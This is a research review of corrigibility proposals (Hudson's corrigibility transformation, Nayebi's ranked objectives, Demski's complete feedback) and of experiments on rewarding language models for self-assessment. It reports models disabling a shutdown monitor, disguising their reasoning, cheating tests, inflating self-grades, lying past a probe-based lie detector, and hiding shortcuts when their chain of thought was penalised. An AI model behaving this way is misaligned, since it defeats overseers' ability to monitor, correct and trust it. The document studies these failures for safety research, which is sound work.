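Soares and colleagues wanted an agent that would obey its shutdown button, neither prevent nor cause the button being pressed, create only agents that also obey, and otherwise pursue its normal goal. Utility indifference does not meet all five requirements. An indifferent planner has no reason to build helpers that obey stop requests, or to give up any points to keep its own receiver working. If the receiver needs a new battery and replacing it loses 0.1 points, the planner expects 10 points without the replacement and 9.9 with it, so it does not replace the battery.

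The agent's compensation for being stopped also depends on its own expectations, which gives it a motive to inflate them. If the planner could convince itself that carrying on would be worth 100 points, it would receive 100 points for being stopped, so it would gain by provoking a stop. Fixing the compensation in advance creates a different problem. Suppose carrying on is worth 15 points if the river stays clear and 5 if it floods, and the compensation is fixed at the average of 10. The planner would then provoke a stop if it expected a flood and block one if it expected the river to stay clear.

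Later designs meet more of the requirements. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) presents agents that satisfy all five, plus a sixth requirement that the paper adds. But it also describes an agent that provably meets every requirement and is still less corrigible than people would like, so the list is incomplete.

*Corrigibility Transformation* reviews two other approaches. In the off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, an agent tries to do what a person wants but is unsure what that is. It accepts a stop request because the request is evidence that stopping is best. This works only if the agent is already trying to serve that person, and it can fail even then if each knows things the other doesn't. Orseau and Armstrong's safely interruptible agents learn to pursue their goal as if nobody would interrupt them, but they obey any interruption. The method requires a description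 of the world that leaves out the agent and the stop signals.

### The corrigibility transformation

Rubi Hudson, who published *Corrigibility Transformation* at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, starts by making resistance easier. The method has four steps:

1. Let the agent refuse any update, including a stop request, at no cost.
2. Predict how well each action would serve the original goal if the agent refused all updates.
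3. Pay the agent that predicted value whether or not it refuses, and add a small bonus d if it accepts.
4. Make the agent myopic, so that it cares only about this payment.

As a formula, the new reward is

R = Q(state, action, refusing) + d if the agent accepts

Q is the predicted total of future rewards under the original goal. For the planner at the water plant, the values are these:

| Choice | Original goal | Transformed goal |
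|---|---|---|
| Work and refuse stop requests | 10 | 10 |
| Work and accept stop requests | 5 | 10 + d |
| Unplug the receiver, refuse | 9 | 9 |
| Unplug the receiver, accept | 9 | 9 + d |

Under the original goal, the planner works and refuses. Under the transformed goal, it works and accepts, for any d above zero.

The planner must be able to refuse a request without penalty because the designers could never list all the ways to block one. The planner might unplug the receiver, jam the signal or hide whatever would make the engineers send the request. If it can simply refuse without penalty, these other methods are wasted effort, so the only resistance left is a yes-or-no choice that the designers control. They then remove the advantage of refusing by giving the planner as much reward for accepting as it would get for refusing.

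Myopia would not be enough without the change to the prediction. If a myopic planner were rewarded with the ordinary forecast of its future rewards, it would still get 9 for unplugging the receiver and 5 for accepting requests, because that forecast accounts for the chance of a stop.

The bonus gives the planner no reason to provoke a stop, because the planner receives d for being willing to accept a request, even if none arrives. The method also doesn't rely on deceiving the planner. The planner can accurately predict that it will probably have to stop, but its reward doesn't depend on whether it does.

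### What the theorem guarantees

Hudson proves that the transformed goal is corrigible, which here means that the agent's best actions would stay the same even if it were guaranteed to keep its goal through any requested update. Hudson also proves that, until an update request arrives, the agent serves the original goal as well as it did before the transformation.

The theorem covers every "basic" goal, meaning one that does not value the agent's having a particular goal. Clean water is a basic goal, but it stops being one if the water must come from an agent that will always want clean water. The comparison of performance also assumes that the world responds to the agent's actions, not to its goal. This would be false if the engineers treated the planner differently after reading its code, though Hudson expects people to cooperate more readily with a corrigible agent.

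When the agent is sure to keep its goal, no other corrigible goal serves the original goal better than the transformed one. The transformed goal also gives the agent no reason to resist an interruption halfway through an action. If the agent has a rich enough choice of actions, only goals that reward the choice of an action, and not its consequences, have this property.

The guarantee covers only requests sent through channels the designers chose. This lets the agent resist a hacker, but it also means whoever controls the channels controls the agent. Hudson warns that these people could use updates to make an agent serve private interests. The guarantee also requires that blocking the channels lower the agent's reward. If unplugging the receiver carried no penalty, an agent that unplugged it and accepted requests would earn 10 + d, the same as if it had left the receiver plugged in.

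The transformed goal does not make the agent maintain its own controls. If the receiver's battery is flat and replacing it costs 0.1 points, the planner earns 9.9 + d for replacing it and 10 + d for leaving it. Utility indifference had the same weakness. Hudson acknowledges that an agent may prevent shutdown as a side effect, and that it may do serious damage before anyone sends a request.

### Created agents and changes to the agent's own mind

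An agent that accepts correction could still build a helper that does not. Suppose a helper that ignores the engineers is worth 12 points to the planner, while an obedient one is worth only 8 because the engineers might stop it. Hudson extends the transformation by letting the planner refuse updates on behalf of every agent it creates, and every agent those agents create. The prediction then assumes the planner refuses them all, so the obedient helper is also worth 12. A disobedient helper might still be easier to build, so the extension adds a penalty larger than any advantage this could give.

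This extension assumes that the designers know which actions create agents that resist correction. Hudson offers no general definition of creating an agent, but suggests that, for now, designers could treat any action that trains a neural network on an incorrigible goal as creating such an agent.

The timing of the reward addresses changes to the agent's own goal or beliefs. The agent receives the reward after choosing an action but before carrying it out, so anything the action does to the agent's mind comes too late to raise that reward. Under utility indifference, the agent had a motive to inflate its expectations, which this timing removes. Hudson proves that the agent has no incentive to change its own goal either, even if training has mistakenly taught it to value the reward itself.

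The proof does not cover false inputs. Suppose the original goal at the water plant rewards clean readings. An accurate prediction is then 10 for moving the sensor to a tank of clean water and 8 for full treatment. The transformed planner will move the sensor, though it will still accept any request to stop. Hudson responds that people can correct a corrigible agent when this kind of tampering happens. But the engineers have to find out first, and the clean readings give them no sign that anything is wrong.

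### Two grid worlds and a monitored programmer

Hudson tested the method in two simple simulated worlds. In one, an agent had to cross two tiles to reach a goal, and each tile had a 90 per cent chance of shutting the agent down. One tile stood for a designated channel and the other for an undesignated one. Each tile had its own button that disabled it. The agent was supposed to disable the undesignated tile, cross the designated one and accept a shutdown there.

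Hudson trained agents in five ways, with 64 runs for each. The results when both tiles were active at the start were these:

| Training | Accepted shutdown | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Standard actor-critic | 6% | 88% |
| Small reward for accepting | 6% | 86% |
| Large reward for accepting | 9% | 86% |
| Unable to refuse | 0% | 48% |
| Transformed goal | 89% | 11% |

The agent with the transformed goal rarely reached its destination because it accepted nearly every shutdown, as intended. When no tile was active, it reached its destination in every run. The agents that could not refuse disabled the designated tile in 62.5 per cent of the runs in the table, which free refusal should prevent.

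In the other world, an agent earned reward for picking fruit, ripe or unripe. Some of the unripe fruit was supervised, meaning that picking it usually triggered an update that would make the agent pick only ripe fruit. The agent was supposed to ignore whether fruit was supervised when choosing what to pick, and to accept the update when it came.

| Training | Updates accepted, plentiful fruit | Medium | Sparse |
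|---|---|---|---|
| Standard actor-critic | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Small reward for accepting | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Large reward for accepting | 96% | 88% | 74% |
| Unable to refuse | 30% | 48% | 65% |
| Transformed goal | 98% | 98% | 95% |

Where fruit was plentiful, the agents that could not refuse picked an average of 0.33 supervised fruits, compared with 7.8 for the standard agents. They had learned to avoid the updates, so they picked fewer ripe fruits. The large reward did almost as well as the transformation when fruit was plentiful, but agents trained with it sometimes ignored nearby ripe fruit to look for supervised fruit.

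These worlds are tiny, and their designer knew every update channel in advance. They show that standard training can produce resistance even in very simple settings and that the transformation can remove it there, but they provide little evidence about larger systems.

In a third experiment, Hudson asked three language models to solve programming tasks that they could pass only by cheating the tests, while a monitor read their reasoning and threatened to shut them down if they planned to cheat. The models disabled the monitor 73 per cent of the time when the prompt told them they could, but only 1 per cent of the time when the prompt described the transformed goal. Attempts to disguise their reasoning also fell, from 17 per cent to almost zero.

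That prompt told the models to act as though they would disable the monitor, without disabling it. The result shows mainly that the models could follow an unusual instruction. Hudson suggests training on the transformed reward as a next step. The models still cheated about 92 per cent of the time, because the transformation leaves the original goal unchanged.

### Relying on a prediction

The transformed reward is a prediction, so whether the agent accepts correction depends on the accuracy of the critic that makes it. Suppose the critic at the water plant believes that the planner's refusals fail with probability f, perhaps because the software sometimes ignores them. The predicted value of working and refusing is then

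10 × (1 − f/2)

When f is above 0.2, this is less than the 9 points for unplugging the receiver, so the planner will unplug it and accept any requests that still get through. Hudson proposes predicting each action's value on the further condition that refusal succeeds, but the critic must then estimate that value accurately.

It also needs evidence about refusals, which a well-trained agent would hardly ever make. When no request arrives, accepting and refusing lead to the same outcomes, so those occasions can train both predictions. But the agent still has to refuse some requests during training to learn what happens afterwards. Hudson conjectures that the frequency of these refusals could fall towards zero.

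A critic trained for accuracy may also prefer actions with predictable results. Hudson would prevent this by having two critics compete. Hudson also recommends putting the critic and the planner in the same neural network, which gives them the same information, but training the planner then also changes the network that the critic relies on. Steven Byrnes wanted to keep belief-forming parts away from that influence.

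A commenter on an early version of the proposal objected that developers now train nearly all such systems with policy-gradient methods, which do not need an estimate of every action's value. Hudson replied that the critic's estimates can guide these methods. Suppose d is 0.5 and the planner is equally likely to work and accept (10.5 points), work and refuse (10), or unplug the receiver and accept (9.5). The average is 10, so training can make the first choice, which is half a point above that, more likely and the third, which is half a point below, less likely. For language models, Hudson suggests estimating the value of the situation before and after the words that make up an action.

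The commenter also noted that the critic must first learn what happens when the agent refuses updates, which might require running an incorrigible agent for a long time. That seems safe only in a simulation. Hudson thinks developers could shorten this stage by starting with a model that already understands the world well, and that the remaining danger is common to all training outside simulations. This is a fair reply to the concern about training time, but designers would still need other safeguards while the agent is learning.

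Hudson assumes that the agent chooses actions for what they cause, as causal decision theory recommends. The commenter also objected that language models can adopt other decision theories, and that training may not make them pursue reward at all. Hudson thinks training is likely to produce causal reasoning but is not sure that anyone can guarantee it. Hudson argues that a model that does not pursue any goal has less reason to resist correction, and that training on the transformed reward will still reinforce accepting it.

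### Correcting beliefs as well as rewards

Even an agent that accepts every update may go wrong if its trainers can't express the correction they want. Abram Demski proposes "complete feedback", which would let the trainer correct any proposition inside the system.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the system receives feedback only on its rewards and observations. It has to guess everything else, and a guess earns credit only by helping to predict those rewards and observations. At the water plant, the system might guess that its job is to "make the water clean" or to "make the reading clean". Both guesses predict the same rewards while the sensor stays in the outlet pipe. If the planner moves the sensor, the second guess correctly predicts a high reward, so the feedback supports it. The engineers could punish the planner for moving sensors, but that would also fit a third guess, "do whatever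 will earn reward". Demski concludes that no pattern of rewards can rule out such wireheading hypotheses, whereas a trainer with complete feedback could reject them directly.

Demski explains the idea using logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. It works like a betting market in which programs called traders buy and sell shares in propositions. A share pays 1 if its proposition turns out to be true, so a price of 0.7 represents a probability of 70 per cent. Traders that bet well become richer and have more influence on prices.

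With complete feedback, the trainer can insert any trader into this market. To correct the belief that the planner's job is to make the reading clean, the engineers would add a trader that bets against that belief. They could also cancel an existing trader's influence by adding one that works out all its trades and makes the opposite ones.

Demski thinks such a system would in some sense have no incentive to avoid feedback, but admits that this needs a better formulation. If the system predicts that its trainer will soon tell it that doing nothing is best, it will stop acting immediately. A trainer who doesn't want that can plan to say "stop from now on" instead, which gives the system no reason to stop early.

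The danger is that the system might manipulate people into giving feedback that it would then treat as true. Demski therefore wants it to distinguish legitimate from illegitimate feedback. It would accept all past corrections but would not trust future ones that it obtained by manipulation. It would also have to work to keep its feedback legitimate.

The trainer would have to teach it this distinction. A hypothesis that starts with enough influence might still lead the system to manipulate its trainer into reinforcing that hypothesis. The trainer must notice such a hypothesis and bet against it. Demski therefore presents complete feedback as necessary for safety but far from sufficient.

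Byrnes objects that editing beliefs works against the training that keeps them accurate. Suppose engineers want to stop the planner from considering moving the sensor, so they cut the world model's probability that moving it would change the reading from 0.9 to 0.1. If the true probability is 0.9 and each day's training closes a tenth of the remaining gap, more than half of the edit will be gone within a week. Training might also get around the edit in a way the engineers did not expect.

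He would rather leave the beliefs accurate and change what the agent wants. His example is an AI system that knows about biological weapons. Its designers could make it unwilling to help someone build them without making its knowledge false. Demski agrees that a system needs some agency to refuse dangerous requests, and notes that logical induction can represent desires as well as beliefs. Byrnes does not object to feedback that only chooses between self-consistent forecasts.

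Byrnes's objection limits what complete feedback can do about wireheading. The prediction "Moving the sensor will produce a high reward" is true, so an accurate world model will keep making it. The engineers can make a lasting correction only to the separate claim that they want a high reward. He also asks whether agents that judge plans with their current evaluator could avoid wireheading without complete feedback.

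Giving a neural network complete feedback would require tools that could find and change a belief about the purpose of its job. This looks easy in logical induction because the propositions are written down. Even with such tools, the engineers could correct only mistakes they knew about. If nobody had noticed the lead in the water, for example, nobody would think to bet against the belief that the water was safe.

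### Ranking obedience above the task

Aran Nayebi's approach puts obedience ahead of the task from the start. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* first proves that no single reward can secure all five of Soares and colleagues' requirements if an agent maximises the discounted total of that reward and may face certain temptations. These include a way to rewire its reward and disasters that it finds mildly rewarding. The result does not apply to Hudson's transformed goal, because a myopic agent does not maximise a total over time.

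Nayebi instead gives the agent five separate objectives, ranked in this order:

1. Wait for human approval before acting.
2. Keep the off switch working as well as it would if the agent did nothing.
3. Say only things that are true.
4. Avoid changing how well a range of other goals could be achieved.
5. Do the task.

In the simplest version, the agent can act at once and disable the switch, wait for a person's decision, or turn itself off. Its goal is the sum of the objectives, weighted so that the task can never outweigh obedience. For example, suppose the task is worth between −10 and 10 points and has a weight of 1. If the smallest harmful impact scores −1 on the fourth objective, weights of 43, 23, 22 and 21 on the first four objectives satisfy Nayebi's conditions.

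An agent scores +1 on the first objective for waiting and −1 for acting without approval. This objective is weighted by 43, so an agent that doesn't wait loses 2 × 43 = 86 points. It could gain at most 44 points on truthfulness, 21 on impact and 20 on the task, or 85 in total, so it will wait whatever the task is worth. Nayebi proves that every optimal agent in this one-step game waits, leaves the switch working, tells the truth and avoids lasting side effects, and only then pursues the task.

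If the agent has to learn its objectives, the guarantee becomes a limit on the probability of failure, and that limit rises in proportion to the agent's errors. With the weights above and perfect planning, an error of 0.1 points in the total score would allow a failure probability of up to 93 per cent. Larger weights widen the safety margins, but they also magnify errors in the objectives. The limit depends on the largest error in any possible situation, so a large error in just one situation can make the guarantee worthless.

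Nayebi extends the theorem to many steps and to agents that create others with the same objectives, but only if every safety margin is larger than anything the agent could gain later. The smallest margin is at most the weight on impact, while the possible gain is more than 9γ/(1 − γ) times that weight, where γ is the discount factor on future rewards. The condition can therefore hold only if γ is below 0.1. Each step then counts for less than a tenth as much as the one before, so the guarantee does not cover agents that plan far ahead.

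An agent may accept every correction and still make people worse off. Nayebi proves that corrigibility and benefit to people are independent. To guarantee a benefit in the one-step game, Nayebi assumes that shutting down does no harm on average and that the person stops the agent whenever stopping looks better. At the water plant, a planner could truthfully report that the sensor reads "clean", wait for approval of selective treatment, and get it from engineers who don't know about the lead.

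Nayebi argues that an agent proposing a flawed sensor would lose points on the second and fourth objectives, because these compare the outcome with what would have happened without the agent. This would help if the new sensor were worse than the old one, but not if both missed lead, since installing the new one would leave that fault unchanged.

The first version of *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, from July 2025, called the framework implementable and suggested ways to measure each objective in language models, such as testing factual accuracy to measure truthfulness. It concluded that the remaining risk lay in the quality of those measurements. The 2026 version adds that the results are not a ready-made solution for current language models.

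Nayebi also considers an agent whose objectives an attacker has overwritten. No program can decide, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. The proof takes any computer program and builds an agent that does something catastrophic if the program finishes running and does nothing otherwise. Predicting whether that agent will misbehave therefore requires predicting whether the program will finish, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can do this.

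The result concerns a test for all agents, so it does not rule out proving that a particular, carefully designed agent is safe. Nayebi argues that checking an agent over a limited number of steps is feasible, even for an auditor who cannot see the model's internal details. But a check based on samples of behaviour can miss rare failures. If an agent misbehaves once in a million runs, an auditor who watches a thousand runs has about a 0.1 per cent chance of seeing it.

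## What happens when language models are rewarded for their own accuracy?

Theorists mostly study idealised agents or agents that move around small grids. Language models allow tests closer to real practice, because developers already train them by reward and can ask them to judge their own work. A model can grade its answer, state its confidence in it, or report that it took a shortcut. An evaluator or a world model would do these tasks in an agent, and researchers have tried rewarding each one. In almost all of their experiments, the same network both acts and judges.

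### Letting a model set its own reward

Africa and Ting compared three ways of rewarding a model for its answers. In the control condition, the model gave no grade, and its reward was the true score of its answer. In the "honest" condition, the model also graded its answer between 0 and 1, but the grade did not affect the reward. In the self-grading condition, the model's grade was the reward.

Two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, trained for 500 rounds on each of three tasks: deciding whether a film review was positive, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. The true score of a summary came from ROUGE, a formula that measures how much the summary's wording overlaps with a reference summary.

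When Llama was rewarded according to its own grades for its summaries, it soon graded them at about 0.95, while their true score stayed near 0.05. With ordinary training the true score was about 0.20, so the self-grading model was mostly no longer doing the task. A world model trained on the planner's reward would fail in the same way.

On summaries, the model's grade exceeded the true score by about 0.92 when the grade controlled the reward and by about 0.55 when it didn't. Both conditions used the same prompts, so the difference of 0.37 comes from control over the reward. The 0.55 gap remained without an incentive to inflate grades, but the model also had no incentive to grade accurately. Some of that gap may come from the scale, since even good summaries share only some of their words with the reference and get low ROUGE scores. On arithmetic and film reviews, where right and wrong are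 clear, grades that didn't control the reward were about right or slightly too low.

A model can inflate its own grades and still do the task. Mistral kept an accuracy of 0.75 on arithmetic while overrating itself, and Africa and Ting suggest that a capable model may treat doing the task and inflating the grade as separate sources of reward.

Africa and Ting reasonably call the inflated grades wireheading, but the experimenters had given the model control of the evaluator. The experiment shows that a model quickly learns to exploit such an option during ordinary training, not that it would take over an evaluator its designers had tried to keep out of reach. Africa and Ting also warn that a more aware model might inflate its grades even when they don't affect its reward, for example to influence whether its developers release it.

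### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

Many developers have tried rewarding a model based on how sure it seems, because this needs no answer key, though few would let a model set its own reward directly. Some methods reward a model for giving high probability to its own words. Others have it answer the same question many times and reward the answers that match the majority.

These rewards test part of the idea of penalising reported uncertainty. In the rule R = S − k × U, the planner's reward falls as the world model becomes less certain. Here the researchers keep only the uncertainty term, and the same network produces the uncertainty and earns the reward.

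*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) analyses what happens when a model is rewarded for agreeing with the majority vote among its own answers. Suppose 40 per cent of its answers to a maths problem are "12", and every other answer is rarer. Training rewards "12" and penalises moving too far from the model's present behaviour. If β is the strength of that penalty, a complete update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). With β equal to 1, three complete updates raise the share of "12" from 40 per cent to 64, then 83, then 93. A real training step makes only part of a complete update, but the paper proves that the share tends to 100 per cent as long as each step raises it and the majority answer stays the same.

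The calculation doesn't depend on whether "12" is correct. If it is, the model's accuracy on that problem rises from 40 per cent to nearly 100, but if it isn't, the model stops giving correct answers to the problem.

He and colleagues trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on about 17,000 maths problems and tested it on competition questions. At first, training on majority votes matched or beat training on the correct answers. Later, the reward from voting kept rising while accuracy fell. They varied four training settings across five kinds of reward, and performance eventually declined under nearly every combination. Even the most stable settings they found led to collapse after about 1,000 steps.

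When the model was trained on single problems with a reward for certainty, its preferred answer changed between right and wrong on only 3 of 25. On the other 22, it became surer of the answer it had preferred at the start.

The five rewards failed in different ways. One used the probability of the whole answer, which is the product of the probabilities of its words. If every word has a probability of 0.9, a 10-word answer has a probability of about 0.35 and a 100-word answer less than 0.00003, so the model learned to give short answers. Two others averaged the model's uncertainty over all its words, and the model learned to pad its answers with repetition, which is easy to predict. Both behaviors are clear cases of gaming, because the formulas worked as written. They also resemble what the planner did when it ran the water plant at half capacity, since the model became more certain by simplifying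 its own output.

It is harder to say whether majority voting counts as tampering. The votes are counted correctly, but they are the model's own answers, so training changes the measure as well as the behaviour. This is tampering in the sense that the process producing the reward changes, although the results give no evidence that the model planned it.

*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) gives evidence that wrong votes cause the collapse. Its experiments compared training on majority votes with training on the same votes after the wrong ones were removed. Performance stayed stable without the wrong votes, but with them the majority answers became steadily less accurate, and then performance dropped sharply. The researchers needed the correct answers to identify the wrong votes, so this filtering can't be used to prevent the collapse where no answer key exists.

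Wrong votes on one problem do not always harm the model on others, though. When He and colleagues trained a model on six problems, one at a time, where the reward mostly favoured wrong answers, the model went from wrong to right on two other problems. Training strengthened the model's existing preferences, which helped on those two problems because it already leaned towards the correct answers. A better test score is therefore poor evidence that a reward favours correct answers.

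Collapse also depends on the number of problems. He and colleagues saw no collapse in 600-step runs with 128 problems or fewer, and consistent collapse with 512 or more. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, attributes this to the parameters that problems share. An update that makes an answer more likely on one problem also makes it more likely on others. With enough problems, these effects reinforce one another until the model may give the same answer to everything. In Ding's simplified model, doubling the strength of the link between problems cuts the number of problems needed for collapse to roughly a quarter.

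Ding then trained a small network without the shared direction through which the problems influenced one another. The network no longer collapsed, but it did so again once Ding restored the direction. This is some support for keeping parts of a network apart, although Ding separated problems rather than jobs, as Byrnes wants to do.

Several remedies delay or prevent the collapse. *RESTRAIN* (2025) spreads the reward over all the model's answers instead of only the most common one, penalises low-confidence answers, and gives less weight to questions where the model's answers are inconsistent. It reports steadier training and better results on hard maths and science questions. Another remedy gives a bonus for rare answers, but *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) finds that whether this works can depend on one line of arithmetic.

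GRPO, a common training method, has the model answer each question several times. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the spread of rewards in the group. A fixed bonus prevented collapse when the researchers added it before the division, but not when they added it afterwards. This is probably because the spread shrinks as the answers converge. If 15 answers out of 16 agree, the reward for the other answer is 0.94 below the average. The division increases that gap to about 3.9, but it doesn't increase a bonus added afterwards.

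These results count against one version of the uncertainty penalty, in which the reward for certainty also trains the part that reports the uncertainty. They are weaker evidence about the version Hoang had in mind, where the planner receives the penalty, a separate world model reports U, and the rule also keeps the estimated score S. The planner at the water plant would at least have to interfere with the world model to get the false certainty that these networks produced simply by learning.

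### Paying for honest confidence

A model can report its uncertainty usefully if somebody checks the report against the right answer. Ordinary training by reward scores only the answer, giving 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong, so it doesn't penalize wild guesses. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) finds that such training makes models worse calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence matches their accuracy less closely.

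Damani and colleagues' remedy in that paper is RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model reasons, answers, and then states a confidence q between 0 and 1. Its reward is

R = C − (q − C)²

where C is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The subtracted term is the quadratic penalty that the water plant's engineers used on the world model. If the answer has a chance p of being correct, the average reward works out as

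p² − (q − p)²

If the model has a 70 per cent chance of being right, it earns an average reward of 0.49 by reporting 0.7, but 0.40 by claiming certainty. Reporting its true chance of being right, p, is still the best choice, and earns an average of p², which grows as the model's answers improve.

The correctness reward therefore deals with a problem of using the quadratic penalty alone. A forecaster at the plant could lower its penalty by making the town's tank run dry more predictably. Similarly, a model that states its confidence in its own answers could lower its penalty by choosing answers that are sure to be wrong. Under RLCR, a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns exactly 0, while an honest attempt with any chance of success earns more on average.

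*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the logarithmic rule, whose penalty has no upper limit, could lead a model to give wrong answers with almost no confidence. If the reward used this rule instead of the quadratic one, a model that reported its confidence honestly would average less than zero whenever its chance of being right was below about 65 per cent. It would score higher by giving an answer it knew was wrong and reporting almost no confidence in it.

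A limited penalty can also fail if it is weighted too heavily. If the designers doubled the quadratic penalty, an honest model with a chance p of being correct would average a reward of 2p² − p, which is negative when p is between zero and one half. The weight on accuracy also mattered for the uncertainty penalty, but here the designers can calculate a safe value.

Across a range of datasets, RLCR improved calibration without reducing accuracy, both on the kinds of questions used in training and on others. Giving more weight to answers with higher stated confidence when combining several attempts at a question also improved accuracy. This weighting can select a correct answer even when a wrong one is more common, which a simple majority vote cannot do.

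*RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same reward and also uses the confidence a model expresses in its reasoning before it answers. Its stated aim is to improve calibration without substantially reducing accuracy, which is a more modest goal than improving both.

Training may not make a model honest about its confidence, even when honesty would earn the most reward. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), a model with 3 billion parameters had to state its confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. It settled on 10 for hundreds of training steps while its answers improved. Its written analysis often expressed high confidence, so it was probably using a scale from 0 to 10.

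The quadratic penalty can reinforce this mistake. Suppose the model is right 40 per cent of the time. A report of 10 then brings an average penalty of 0.33, while a report of 100 brings 0.60. Reporting 10 beats reporting 100 until accuracy passes 55 per cent. The honest report, 40, would bring a penalty of 0.24, but a model that only tries high numbers on the wrong scale won't learn to give it. The same mistake occurred under a reward that ignored confidence, so the penalty was not the only cause.

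An engineer who compared the model's stated confidence with its written analysis would quickly notice the error. The model states its confidence as a number and the designers have an answer key, so they can easily correct the faulty part. But RLCR depends on that key, so it can't help with questions that nobody can mark.

RLCR gives one total reward to a text that contains both the answer and the confidence, so it doesn't test separate training either. Byrnes would reward the answering part for being right and the reporting part only for accuracy. The two arrangements favour the same behaviour in this task, because a better answer never requires a less honest report. They would favour different behaviour in a task where the model could gain by misleading someone.

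### Rewarding honesty with a lie detector

Human raters sometimes prefer pleasing falsehoods to the truth, and a model trained on their choices may learn to tell them. A lie detector could help the raters. Researchers build one by training a small classifier, called a probe, on a model's activations, which are the numbers the network computes as it processes text.

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) asked whether a model trained using a lie detector becomes honest or learns to fool it. They created about 65,000 examples in which a user asks an AI assistant about facts in its instructions, each with a truthful reply and a deceptive one. In one example, an executive asks about problems with an app that had recommended unsuitable content to children, and the deceptive reply denies that anything unusual has happened.

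Cundy and Gleave used 5 per cent of the examples to train the detector. They then simulated raters who preferred lies, except those that the detector caught:

| Reply | Value to the raters |
|---|---|
| Lie that escapes the detector | 2 |
| Truth | 1 |
| Lie that the detector catches | −1 |

If the detector catches a share t of all lies, lying at random earns an average reward of 2 − 3t. This is more than telling the truth earns only if t is below one third. But a model that learns which lies the detector misses can earn 2 every time.

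The training method largely decided which of these happened. With GRPO, the model wrote its own replies and could discover what earned a high reward. With DPO, which learns from a fixed set of paired replies, it had little chance to experiment. The following results come from tests on 100 prompts:

| Training method | Lies the detector caught | Model's replies that were lies |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
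| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, lying rose abruptly once the detector caught fewer than about 70 to 75 per cent of lies. Below that threshold, the model lied in over 85 per cent of its replies, nearly always without setting off the detector used in training. With DPO, lying increased gradually and stayed below 25 per cent at realistic detection rates.

A stronger penalty for moving away from the original, honest model also reduced lying. When the detection rate was about 70 per cent, a strong penalty brought lying down towards zero, while a weak one left about 90 per cent of replies as undetected lies. With the weakest penalty, every reply followed the same template, starting with a note about responding cautiously and moving on to vague "initial reports".

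The detector used the original model's activations, so the model in training could not alter what the detector measured and instead gamed it by finding wording that it misjudged. When Cundy and Gleave replaced the learned reward model with a more powerful one that could access the true values in the table, the model in training generally lied more, because the reward reflected the detector's mistakes more accurately.

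Allowing false alarms on 1 per cent of truthful replies instead of 0.1 per cent raised the detection rate from about 68 to 91 per cent. Cundy and Gleave recommend keeping the detection rate above 90 per cent, giving the model little room to experiment, strongly penalising it for moving away from an honest model, and using another detector that plays no part in training.

Cundy and Gleave's experiment used one dataset, simulated raters and models of at most 8 billion parameters, which earlier training had already made fairly honest. Larger models tend to be easier to read with probes, but they also need fewer examples to learn, so they may exploit rarer mistakes. The experiment showed no clear trend across the model sizes tested.

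Other work suggests that a model can retain accurate information internally while its answers get worse. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) examines models whose answers collapsed to a single verdict during reward training. A probe fixed before this training could still read the truth from the models' activations. In the water plant example, this would be like the world model still registering the lead after the reports had stopped mentioning it.

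The same paper cites a finding that a probe made before training stays largely reliable even when its score counts towards the reward, as long as training does not directly calculate how to change the activations to improve that score. Cundy and Gleave's results show that meeting this condition is not enough to ensure honesty, because a model can still find wording that a fixed detector misjudges.

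*Features as Rewards* (2026) uses one probe to flag invented names and other details in a model's text, and further probes to predict how well the model has corrected or withdrawn them. These predictions serve as rewards. Because the estimates come from dedicated parts with their own training, this design is closer to what Byrnes proposes than asking the model to grade itself.

Cundy and Gleave's detector was also a separate part trained only to be accurate, but its training ended before the model's began. The experiment therefore shows how a planner exploits a fixed estimator, but not whether an estimator that kept learning could stay accurate as the planner learned. None of these experiments tests that, which would require training the two side by side, rewarding the estimator only for accuracy, and letting the planner influence the estimator's data.

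### Penalising what a model writes while it reasons

Many models now write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. This reasoning often openly describes shortcuts, such as rigging a program's tests instead of fixing the program. Developers can use a second model to read the reasoning and flag such plans, and they may be tempted to penalize the first model for the plans that are flagged.

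OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reported that penalising a model's "bad thoughts" did not stop most of the misbehaviour and led the model to hide its intentions. OpenAI advised developers not to put strong pressure of this kind on written reasoning, and to have a separate model summarise it if users needed a cleaner version.

Google later measured the same effect in a run where the penalty was an accident. The details appear in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted by Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Google analysed a small training run that did not contribute to any released model, and found these changes between its start and end:

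| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Words associated with taking shortcuts | Down 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with shortcuts | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts taken without mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

If the features in the second row track the number of shortcuts, shortcuts the model didn't mention became about four times as common. In a comparable run where the penalty was no longer computed from the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. The penalty therefore probably caused the model to leave shortcuts unmentioned, though the evidence is only one pair of runs.

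The mechanism that looked for suspicious words still worked, so the model was gaming the penalty rather than disabling it. But the model's reasoning was also the overseers' best evidence of what it was doing, so the effect on them was like silencing the sensors at the water plant.

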